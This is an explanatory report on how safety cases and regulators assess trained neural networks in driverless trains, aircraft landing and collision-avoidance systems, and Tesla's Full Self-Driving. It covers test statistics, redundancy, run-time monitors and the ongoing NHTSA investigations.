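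Redundancy therefore changes what engineers have to prove. Showing with 95% confidence that one channel misses at most 4% of obstacles takes 74 independent test images without a miss. Showing directly that the three modules together miss at most 1.2 per million takes 2.5 million such images. A train that meets two obstacles a day would need about 3,400 years to encounter that many obstacles. Engineers would have to stage or simulate most of them, and show that the simulated obstacles are as hard to detect as real ones.

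Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding radar and lidar to reduce the risk further. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, supplies its own light and doesn't depend on a person standing out in colour or brightness. But heavy fog or snow can affect cameras and lidar at the same time, so engineers would still need to measure how often both fail together.

### How good does the detector have to be?

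The German project safe.trAIn, which worked on a driverless regional train, chose a very different target. Its detector should miss no more than 1% of the obstacles that it is required to detect. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, expresses this as a probability of failure on demand:

probability of failure = 1 − recall,

where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects. The project counts failures per obstacle rather than per hour because regional trains rarely meet obstacles.

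At the Bremen rate of two obstacles a day, a 1% miss rate would mean about 8 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, more than 8,000 times the Bremen limit. The two targets would agree only if a train met an obstacle once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. The frequency of obstacles matters as much as the quality of the network, and a railway can establish that frequency only by keeping records.

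A target of 1% is also far easier to test. About 300 independent encounters without a miss would support it with 95% confidence, provided they are representative of what the train will meet in service.

The 1% target partly reflects the aim of being "overall as good as driver". European rules allow a railway to justify a new system by following an accepted code of practice, comparing it with a similar system already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The Bremen calculation estimates the risk explicitly, while safe.trAIn uses the human driver as its reference system.

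Setting a standard for driverless trains is difficult because nobody knows precisely how well drivers detect obstacles. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) reports a shortage of published measurements. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes two conflicting approaches to setting one. Simply assuming one human error in 1,000 hours would produce a fairly demanding standard, but a 2024 accident study by Lahneche and colleagues found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

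A driver may see a car on a level crossing and still hit it because the train can't stop in time, so the 30% figure does not mean that drivers overlook 70% of obstacles. A network with 99% recall might also detect the car too late. A fair comparison of drivers and networks would measure how often each detects the same obstacles and from how far away.

The safe.trAIn project distinguishes between detecting heavy obstacles, which could injure passengers, and detecting people on the track, to protect those people. Zeller notes that detecting people is probably necessary for the public to accept driverless trains. It is also harder, because a person is much smaller than a lorry.

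### What safe.trAIn could and could not show

The project's safety concept has five parts: a controlled development process, redundant detectors, checks that the system gives right answers for the right reasons, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. Lidar and cameras feed several detectors, some of which use machine learning. The system combines their results with a map, the train's position and the output of a separate detector that finds the track. This combination protects against common-cause misses better than six camera channels would, although Zeller gives no measured miss rate for the complete system.

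The researchers examined the network's internals to test whether it had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". Both concepts influenced its "obstacle" output by exactly the same amount, and Zeller infers from this that the network relied on a context common to both. A network that relies on context, much as an imitation-trained car can rely on a dashboard light, could fail when a person appears in unfamiliar surroundings.

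The PROWL monitor is designed to detect objects that do not belong to the specified operating domain. In the examples shown, it flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box. A trolley on the rails should stop the train but a signal box beside them should not, and such monitors cannot distinguish the two by unfamiliarity alone.

To organise the evidence, the project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. Engineers break each concern down into specific goals, set a checkable requirement, and collect evidence on whether it is met. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, admit that setting the thresholds takes expert judgement, because it is often unclear how a given weakness affects the safety of the whole train.

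The project found usable methods for many of the concerns, but not all. It could not show that it had closed the gap between synthetic and real data, or that performance was reliable in corner cases, the unusual situations at the edges of the operating domain. Showing reliability in these cases would require a way to find them and a dependable alarm for situations missing from the training data. The project did not address uncertainty in the network's answers.

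These gaps are especially damaging to the redundancy argument because several channels are most likely to fail together on rare obstacles and in unusual conditions, and simulation is the only practical way to test millions of such cases. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* reports that the participating TÜV certification companies gave the safety concept a conceptual assessment, which falls well short of approval for a train. The project also produced a German specification for describing a railway operating domain.

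Thomas and Conrad propose dividing that domain into very small pieces, which they call micro operational design domains. One piece might be a person on a straight track at dusk in rain. Each piece has its own requirement, training data and tests, so engineers can at least trace a requirement to the examples that represent it. But six kinds of obstacle, four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and three kinds of track make 360 pieces, and supporting a 1% target separately in each would take about 108,000 encounters in total.

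Even with such measures, Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach only a low level of integrity. For most safety-critical uses, the remaining assurance has to come from the architecture, such as monitors, map checks and different detectors running in parallel. How much assurance these add again depends on how far their failures overlap.

### What the authorities ask

Boucault and colleagues work for EPSF, the French railway safety authority. They set out conditions and open questions but do not reject the use of neural networks. The authority approves whole vehicles or fixed installations, so it would never authorise a neural network on its own. Its decision would depend on how the train uses the network's output.

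One example is a detector that distinguishes people, animals, trees, rocks and smoke. The train brakes for the first four, but for smoke it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed to get away from a possible fire. Mistaking a person for a tree is harmless because the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. An overall accuracy figure would count both errors equally.

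The paper sets four requirements:

1. The developer demonstrates a level of accuracy for a defined area of use, including speed, light and weather.
2. Somebody monitors whether that accuracy lasts. A new windscreen tint or a new design of signal could reduce it.
3. Investigators can reproduce what the system did before an accident, which means keeping the exact version of the network and a recording of its inputs.
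4. Staff have the skills and tools to question the system's output.

Boucault and colleagues consider a formal proof of accuracy unlikely at present and expect a statistical argument instead. They ask how to show that the training data represent the area of use and how many tests would be enough. Those questions apply to the Bremen assessment, which assumes a suitable image database. Freezing the network's weights before service makes the third requirement easier to meet, though the authority leaves open whether this is sufficient.

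Foreste and Viacava's analysis, part of the Europe's Rail research programme, covers the conventional modules around the detector in GoA 3 and GoA 4 trains. They consider each way a module could fail, then account for existing protections such as automatic train protection, assuming that these are fully independent of the automation. This assumption is more plausible than assuming that two camera networks are independent, because train protection enforces speed limits without interpreting images.

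The designers assumed that the automatic driving module needed only "Basic Integrity", the level below SIL 1. Foreste and Viacava could not confirm that this was enough. They also report that safety problems identified in an early version of the specification remained unresolved in a later one, partly because designers and safety experts had barely communicated.

Peleska and colleagues leave perception to a separate team, so their analysis doesn't cover how often a network may miss a person. They warn, however, that perception and the module that decides how to respond can't easily be separated, because together they perform one safety function. Their division of the system helps engineers choose a certification method for each component, but someone still has to assess the complete path from camera to brake.

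Europe's Rail's *TE06 Enabler 6* rates the programme's perception system at technology readiness level 5 to 6 out of 9, which corresponds to validation or demonstration in a relevant environment. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) reports a GoA 4 field trial on an operational railway. Stabling, which means parking trains that are not in service, is a more limited task than running at line speed with passengers.

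### What the standards state

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general safety standard, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at the higher integrity levels. The railway software standard EN 50128 has a similar entry. As worded, these entries concern software that uses artificial intelligence to correct faults in a system, not a frozen network that looks for people on the track or steers a vehicle, though they are probably the source of the common claim that the standards reject neural networks.

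The entry is therefore a poor argument against a trained controller, but that doesn't mean the standards permit one. They also require engineers to trace requirements into source code and to measure code coverage. Thomas and Conrad conclude that such tracing is impossible for a trained network and that measuring code coverage is ineffective.

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and discusses artificial intelligence (AI) in an annex. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the standard describes the challenges only in abstract terms. Thomas and Conrad find no guidance in it on when developers may use AI or how to certify it.

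EN 50129, the standard for safety-related signalling electronics, also applies to the Bremen design. It accepts redundancy as a protection against random hardware faults, but not against systematic faults such as errors learned in training. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows a safety case to include such errors. ANSI/UL 4600 sets no numerical limit on how often they may occur, so the railway and its assessor would have to agree on one.

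## What aviation regulators ask of trained networks

Railway standards offer little guidance on trained networks, but since 2019 aviation regulators have been working out what evidence they would accept. Much of that work began with a landing system from Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The system guides the landing using a neural network that finds the runway in camera images.

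Daedalean studied this system with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) from July 2019 to March 2020. A second joint project, which ran until May 2021, examined a network that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the development process the two projects produced. EASA based its first guidance for machine learning partly on this work.

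The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored its own year-long study of the landing system, conducted by Cruceru, van Dijk and colleagues at Daedalean. The study was partly meant to test whether the European process could also satisfy the FAA. According to a release carried by AVweb (2022), the system recognised both runways from its training data and new ones. This suggests that the network had learned general features of runways, but a flight test programme is far too short to show how rarely it would give an aircraft wrong guidance.

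### Why tracing the code is not enough

Both regulators normally assess airborne software against the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Developers write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They then run tests and measure code coverage. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is suspect because it may do something unintended.

The code that runs a trained network is a short loop that repeats the same arithmetic for each layer. An inspector can trace every line to the requirement "calculate the network's output", and processing a single image executes every line. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can therefore achieve 100% code coverage.

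The same code could run a network that finds runways and one that mistakes motorways for them, because the difference lies in the weights, which the code reads as data. If training has taught the network to treat any long grey strip as a runway, an inspector will find no faulty line of code. No single weight corresponds to the requirement "do not land on a road" either.

### Learning assurance step by step

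EASA asks developers for learning assurance, a planned set of activities meant to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained network must also meet its requirements, work on data it has not seen and tolerate disturbances to its inputs. Engineers draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, so EASA calls the combined process W-shaped.

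Regulators start with the operating domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA wants two descriptions of it, one for the whole system and a more detailed one for the component that contains the network. For a landing system, the system-level description might be "paved runways in daylight, with visibility of at least 5 km". The component's description would have to cover conditions such as the height of the sun, the angle of the approach, the runway markings and whether the surface is wet, and give the range and distribution of each. Developers also have to define what the component does outside these conditions.

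These descriptions determine the data requirements. If the domain includes landing towards a low sun, the data must include enough images of such landings. Developers also have to check the labels, keep the training, validation and test images separate, and record where each image came from and how they used it. Tracing data to its source could have revealed the F-15's wrong engine nozzles.

Before training, the developers choose the candidate networks, the measures of error and the method for selecting among the candidates. They train the candidates and compare them on the validation images. After selecting a network, they run it on the test images, which must not have been used in training or selection. The failures found in this test go into the aircraft's safety assessment.

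The tested network still isn't the one that will fly, because engineers usually train on powerful computers and then convert the network for a much smaller computer on the aircraft, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the 256 possible values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004, and a unit that adds 1,000 inputs of size 1 could be wrong by nearly 4. Most of these errors tend to cancel, but engineers can't assume they always do.

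The developers must therefore verify the converted network on the target hardware, including its accuracy, memory use and running time. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the conversion preserve the performance guarantees. The hardware can also be hard to approve. According to EASA, an appendix to the report that Daedalean later published examines whether graphics processors could comply with the rules for airborne electronics and identifies several challenges.

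A separate check then confirms that the data matched the requirements and that the developers used it correctly. Once the system is in service, the operator or manufacturer has to record its behaviour and watch for declining performance. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports EASA's position that a certified network may not learn in operation. Developers can retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change, which includes analysing which evidence they have to produce again.

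### What 72,500 images can show

One of EASA's objectives asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network might perform on new data. The simplest way to calculate one uses Hoeffding's inequality. Let p be the network's true error rate over all the images it could meet in service, and let q be the share of n test images that it gets wrong. If the test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in service, then for any margin ε

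P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To keep this probability below a chosen value δ, engineers need

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 14.5 / 0.0002, or about 72,500 images. If the network gets 2% of them wrong, engineers can conclude that its true error rate is between 1% and 3%.

The figure of 10⁻⁶ is the chance that the test sample was unrepresentative enough to make this conclusion false, not the network's failure rate per image.

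An error rate of 1% per image is very high by aviation standards. At ten images per second, it amounts to 360 errors per hour. If the network made no errors in the test, a sharper formula would put the true rate at no more than 0.019% with the same confidence, which still allows about seven errors per hour. Using Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of 10⁻⁹ would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ images. The inequality requires more images than necessary when errors are rare, but even the 3/n rule requires 3 billion failure-free trials.

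An even bigger problem is that the images are not independent. At ten images per second, a camera collects 72,500 images in about two hours. If each approach lasts two minutes, they come from only 60 approaches. All the images from one approach show the same runway in the same weather, so a network that fails on one may fail on hundreds. If engineers treated each approach as a single trial, the margin at the same confidence would grow from 0.01 to 0.35. They would need 72,500 separate approaches to reduce it to 0.01 again, and repeated approaches to the same runway on the same afternoon would not be fully independent either.

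### Why large networks get useless bounds

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a network of any size because the test images had no influence on the network. Trying several networks on the same test images weakens this guarantee. If the developers test 1,000 candidates and keep the best, δ must cover all 1,000, which raises the requirement to about 107,000 images. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that developers must carefully control any such comparison.

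A bound based on the training images is much harder to obtain, because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced. With W weights of 32 bits each, there are 2^(32W) possible networks. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives

n = (32W · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

A network the size of DAVE-2, with 250,000 weights, would need about 28 billion images for a margin of 0.01. With 72,500 images, the margin would be about 6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is what researchers call vacuous, meaning that it is true but provides no information.

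Mathematicians have developed bounds that depend on the sizes of the weights rather than on the number of possible networks. EASA commissioned a research project called MLEAP to examine such methods, among other things. In the project's final report, published in May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn that some measures based on the sizes of weights correlate negatively with performance on new data. A developer who used one of these measures to choose between networks could pick the worse one.

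A separate test set avoids this problem and is the better basis for a safety case. However, the developers must then collect a large set of images that they can't use for training, and the result still depends on whether those images represent real landings.

### How the rest of the aircraft is meant to close the gap

The safety assessment includes the components around the network. Cima and colleagues discuss several that could help, including filters, estimates of the network's uncertainty and monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. They consider such monitoring a prerequisite, because a guarantee based on test images applies only to inputs from the same distribution as those images.

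A filter compares each estimate with the aircraft's known motion. If the camera takes ten images per second, an aircraft approaching at 40 m/s moves 4 m between images, so a position estimate that jumps by 100 m from one image to the next must be wrong, and the filter can ignore it. This works well for isolated errors, but a patch of glare, like the aircraft's shadow in TaxiNet's images, can cause errors in many images in a row.

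Other layers have to catch the errors that persist. Suppose that each flight lasts one hour and includes one landing, and that on 1% of landings the network gives persistently wrong guidance. A monitor misses one such case in 1,000, and a back-up fails to correct one in 10,000 of those that remain. The probability of an accident is then

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figures in this example are invented, but multiplying them shows how an architecture can make a system very safe even when its network is unimpressive. The second and third figures are conditional, because the monitor has to work on the landings that the network gets wrong, and the back-up has to work when both the network and the monitor have failed.

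Measuring those probabilities directly takes many landings. By the 3/n rule, supporting the monitor's figure with 95% confidence requires 3,000 landings on which the network is wrong and the monitor catches every error. At a network error rate of 1%, this means about 300,000 landings in total. Supporting the back-up's figure requires 30,000 cases in which both the network and the monitor have failed. These occur once in 100,000 landings, so the test would take 3 billion landings, as many as testing the whole system directly.

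The architecture therefore saves testing only if engineers can test the back-up separately and show that its failures are unrelated to the main network's. A radio signal from the airport could plausibly meet this condition because glare does not affect it. A second camera network could much less plausibly do so, and a pilot looking towards the same low sun may not be fully independent either.

EASA is starting with less critical software. Airborne software has assurance levels based on the worst effect of a failure, from A for catastrophic failures to D for minor ones. For airliners, the customary limits are 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, 10⁻⁷ hazardous ones (level B) and 10⁻⁵ major ones (level C). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only systems with no learned components at level A or B, and only networks that developers trained offline with supervised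 learning.

At level C, the hypothetical network and monitor would meet the ceiling without a back-up, since 0.01 × 0.001 is 10⁻⁵. Showing this would take 300,000 landings, which is still a lot, but developers could conceivably stage or simulate them. EASA won't lower a network's assurance level just because the network is part of a larger system, so even with a good monitor, developers must still do the assurance work on the network itself.

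### Can anyone measure whether the data are complete?

Both the statistics and the monitors depend on data that represent the operating domain. The two-year MLEAP project looked for practical ways to check whether data are representative, using three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and replacing the ACAS Xu collision avoidance table with networks.

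Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. They reviewed over 80 sources and tried the most promising methods first on small data sets and then on larger ones. None of the methods they tested could isolate the effect of even a few of those factors. The results remained "fuzzy", and experts had to interpret them carefully.

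They nevertheless found the results encouraging and ruled out few methods. They recommend using the operating domain to decide which data to collect, then using the trained network's behaviour to find gaps and biases. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't produce a number that a regulator could compare with a threshold, and it can't reveal a condition that is missing from both the description of the domain and the data.

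The three applications also show how far ordinary machine learning targets are from the failure rates aviation allows. The project aimed for no more than one wrong word in ten for speech recognition and 95% accuracy for damage detection. Systems this accurate may help people who check their results, but they would not be acceptable as the only protection against an accident.

### Evidence about the process or about the network

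EUROCAE and SAE, two standards organisations, are developing a common standard for learned systems in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It uses a W-shaped process much like EASA's. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers work and not enough on the network installed in the aircraft. A company could follow every step carefully and still produce a bad network.

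The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed network and show that it meets them. These properties include how closely the network's outputs match the correct answers, the expected error and the confidence in that estimate, how strongly outputs respond to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Developers also have to describe how the network behaves outside its operating domain.

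The disagreement is only partial, because learning assurance also requires tests of the trained network and the deployed version. Those tests can't replace evidence about the process, because their results are meaningful only if the test images were independent of training and correctly labelled, and an inspector can't establish either by examining the finished weights. But the FAA is right that completing a process doesn't establish a failure rate, and a developer who has followed ED-324 would still need to demonstrate one.

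### The rules so far

EASA's guidance started as advice. The second issue of its concept paper (March 2024) uses Daedalean's landing system and Boeing's taxiing system as examples, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The agency can still make such advice compulsory for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (April 2022) set a special condition requiring applicants who wanted to build a neural network into their aircraft systems to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper.

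General rules are still in draft. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that responds to the European Union's AI Act. EASA says the proposal should maintain the current level of safety while allowing AI into more areas of aviation. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

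EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have over decisions and actions. The descriptions in this table come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, but the landing examples are hypothetical.

| Level | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a direct user or a link to decisions | Sorts camera recordings after a flight |
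| 1 | Supports a person's understanding or decisions | Shows the pilot where the runway is |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Flies the approach while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Lands with nobody at the controls |

A system's level of authority does not determine how serious its failure would be. A level 1 display can cause a crash if it points to the wrong place and the pilot believes it, while a level 3 system could perform a task where failure is harmless. A developer therefore needs both the AI level and the software assurance level to work out what evidence to provide.

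On 3 June 2026, EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to level 3 and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. EASA is exploring what it might require, and the proposal does not permit anyone to fly a level 3 system.

Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the planned publication date for the joint standard, ED-324. EASA's September paper lists the agency's main documents and research on AI but doesn't mention the standard, so it doesn't confirm that ED-324 appeared on schedule. The planned first edition covers only software levels C and D because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. After publication, each regulator would still have to accept the standard as a way of complying with its rules.

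The FAA has so far preferred to learn from individual projects, using issue papers in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle what the existing rules don't cover. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which adapt in operation, and limits the first approvals to learned systems. It recommends starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

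Collins Aerospace took this route with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating domain, the data and the training. The two then agreed on a method for showing compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper.

This is an important precedent, but the network performs an easier task than Daedalean's. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can presumably run to generate as many correct answers as they need. Every test on landing images depends on somebody having collected or simulated them.

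### Has anyone certified one?

The FAA's agreement with Collins shows that a regulator will accept a method of assessing a trained network. However, as of early October 2026, no European or American approval of a trained network for a safety-related function on board an aircraft appears to have been announced.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, wrote in 2025 that EASA expected to issue its first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 paper names no approved system and describes assistance to aircrew as one of the uses people are exploring.

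The obvious candidate for approval was PilotEye, a product from Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne that uses cameras to detect other aircraft. O'Connor's *Avidyne, Daedalean To Develop AI-Based Avionics Vision Systems* described it in 2021 as a second set of eyes for the pilot. It would be a level 1 system, and pilots would still be expected to look out of the window when it gave no warning. Even an approval for PilotEye would therefore be little evidence of whether a network could safely steer an aircraft.

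Neither EASA nor the FAA has a general way to approve a network that acts on the flight controls without a pilot. EASA's proposed rules go only as far as level 2, which allows automatic actions under human oversight. Its initial limit on software levels would also rule out most uses in which a wrong command could destroy the aircraft before anyone intervened. The FAA could consider such a system individually, but it advises starting with minor functions instead.

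In Halldale's report, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA asks for explanations that engineers and users can understand, but where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, it expects developers to add other safety measures. This is a reasonable compromise when a network advises a pilot who can recognise its mistakes, but if the network acts alone, those other measures would have to prevent an accident by themselves.

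The FAA's Daedalean study is titled *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. Automatic landing would be most valuable when the pilot of a small aircraft has collapsed and the passengers can't fly. Nobody on board could recognise or correct a mistake, so this use would fall under level 3 and probably under the software levels that EASA excludes for now.

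## Learned driving systems sold to the public

Tesla already sells the public a system in which a trained network steers, brakes and accelerates the car on public roads, while aviation regulators are still deciding how to approve networks that advise a pilot. The system is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that about 2.9 million cars had it.

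"Supervised" has another meaning here, which is that the human driver has to watch the road and correct the network's mistakes. In Simplex terms, the driver is both the run-time monitor and the fallback controller.

### What Tesla has disclosed

In early 2024, Tesla replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with a single network. According to the release notes for version 12, the network replaced over 300,000 lines of code and was trained on millions of video clips. Like DAVE-2, it turns camera images into driving commands, but it controls speed as well as steering and handles junctions, traffic lights and other road users.

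Tesla told European customers that the system was "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data", according to Electrek (2026). It has not published how it chooses the clips, which roads and weather they cover, how it deals with compounding errors, or how often the network would crash if nobody intervened. An outsider therefore cannot check the data against an operating domain, which is the first thing EASA asks of an aircraft developer.

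Tesla classes FSD as Level 2 on the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, so the driver must pay attention throughout and remains responsible for obeying traffic law. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it has repeatedly told drivers this. Critics reply that the product's name has encouraged drivers to hand over full control.

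### A conventional system beside the network

NVIDIA, which built DAVE-2, supplies a different design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The company said in January 2026 that an end-to-end network does most of the driving while a conventional driving system runs in parallel. An evaluator checks whether the network can handle the situation safely. If it can't, the conventional system takes over. The car is still Level 2, so the driver is a second fallback.

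Wayve, a British company, sells an end-to-end driving network to carmakers. Nissan plans to combine it with its own lidar-based perception system, which is meant to improve collision avoidance.

As with obstacle detection on trains, the conventional system helps only if it can detect the hazard by itself. Radar can detect a stopped lorry in low sun, but neither radar nor lidar can tell the colour of a traffic light. The network and the conventional system must both read the colour from a camera image, each probably using a trained network, so they may well make the same mistake.

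The evaluator is also a potential weak point. If it relies on the network's confidence, it will not intervene when the network assigns high confidence to an unsafe plan. NVIDIA did not state in its announcement how often the evaluator misses an unsafe plan or rejects a safe one.

### Five million miles between collisions

Tesla's main public evidence for the safety of FSD is the distance driven between collisions. On a safety page launched in November 2025, it claimed about 5 million miles between major collisions with FSD in use, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Taken at face value, these figures would make a driver using FSD about seven times safer than average. *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026) reports that Tesla also gave its self-published statistics to the Dutch regulator, and that independent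 researchers told Reuters the statistics amounted to misleading marketing.

One reason to doubt the comparison is the type of road. Suppose that all drivers, with or without FSD, have one collision per 4 million miles on motorways and one per 500,000 miles elsewhere. If people using FSD cover 80% of their distance on motorways, their rate is

0.8/4 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 collisions per million miles.

If the average driver covers only 30% on motorways, the rate is

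0.3/4 + 0.7/0.5 ≈ 1.5 collisions per million miles.

FSD would appear about two and a half times safer in this invented example, although it makes no difference to safety on either type of road.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash. Tesla counts a major collision when the airbags or similar restraints fire, which its cars report automatically. Most other cars don't send such reports, so the national figure has to come from police records and estimates. If that figure includes any crashes in which these restraints didn't fire, it makes the average driver look worse than Tesla's definition would.

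Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA uses a 15-second window in its current investigation of poor visibility. If a driver takes over from a failing system and crashes eight seconds later, NHTSA would count the crash and Tesla would not. The average American car is also older than the average Tesla and has fewer automatic safety features.

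The most serious problem is that drivers intervene. When a driver grabs the wheel and avoids a lorry, the network's mistake is not counted in the collision figure. Drivers may also switch FSD off before a difficult stretch, so the riskiest miles are counted as driving without FSD. Even a perfect comparison would therefore measure a person and a network together, and could not establish how safe the network would be alone.

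### Red lights and oncoming lanes

NHTSA does not approve driver assistance systems before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency investigates if problems emerge. On 7 October 2025 it opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody.

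Most of the incidents were of two kinds. In the first, the car drove through a red light, sometimes after stopping for it. Six of these cases ended in crashes, four of which caused injuries. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. In the second, the car entered a lane for oncoming traffic or tried to turn the wrong way into a road, sometimes despite wrong-way signs.

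Since the driver is legally responsible, NHTSA is focusing on whether FSD makes some manoeuvres so unexpectedly that nobody could supervise them. By 3 December, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. The agency then asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla obtained an extension to 23 February 2026. In January it told the agency that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026), although many may be unrelated to any violation. The investigation was still open in April, and no outcome appears to have been announced since.

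These counts can't be turned into a failure rate. NHTSA has asked how many miles cars drove with FSD on, but has not published a figure. Some complaints may be mistaken, and many drivers who correct an error never report it.

### When the cameras can't see

The second investigation concerns a run-time monitor that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. FSD relies entirely on cameras because Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and the company added the monitor to compensate.

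NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either missed the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

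The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started work on an improved monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla's safety argument depends on its fleet records, but the company said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently. NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

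The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes it as the step that typically precedes a recall. The latest official action found on the public record is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026. The agency asks how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, how long the monitor takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

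The public can see little of this evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or consisted of Tesla's redaction requests. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three more deadly US crashes in federal records. The records list FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, as engaged, but don't show whether either caused the crash.

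### The driver as a safety device

As with any other fallback, a safety engineer would want to know how quickly the human responds, how often the human fails, and whether the human fails at the same time as the system.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking control from automation. The average response took about 2.7 seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 81 m in that time. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64 m, so the driver needs a warning about 145 m before an obstacle to stop in time. An alert immediately before the crash, like those that NHTSA describes, comes too late for the driver to stop.

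In most of those studies, drivers received an alert, but a car that sets off through a red light may not give one. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it travels more than 7 m in 2.7 seconds and is probably already in the junction.

Attention also declines over time. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. The participants missed more hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on.

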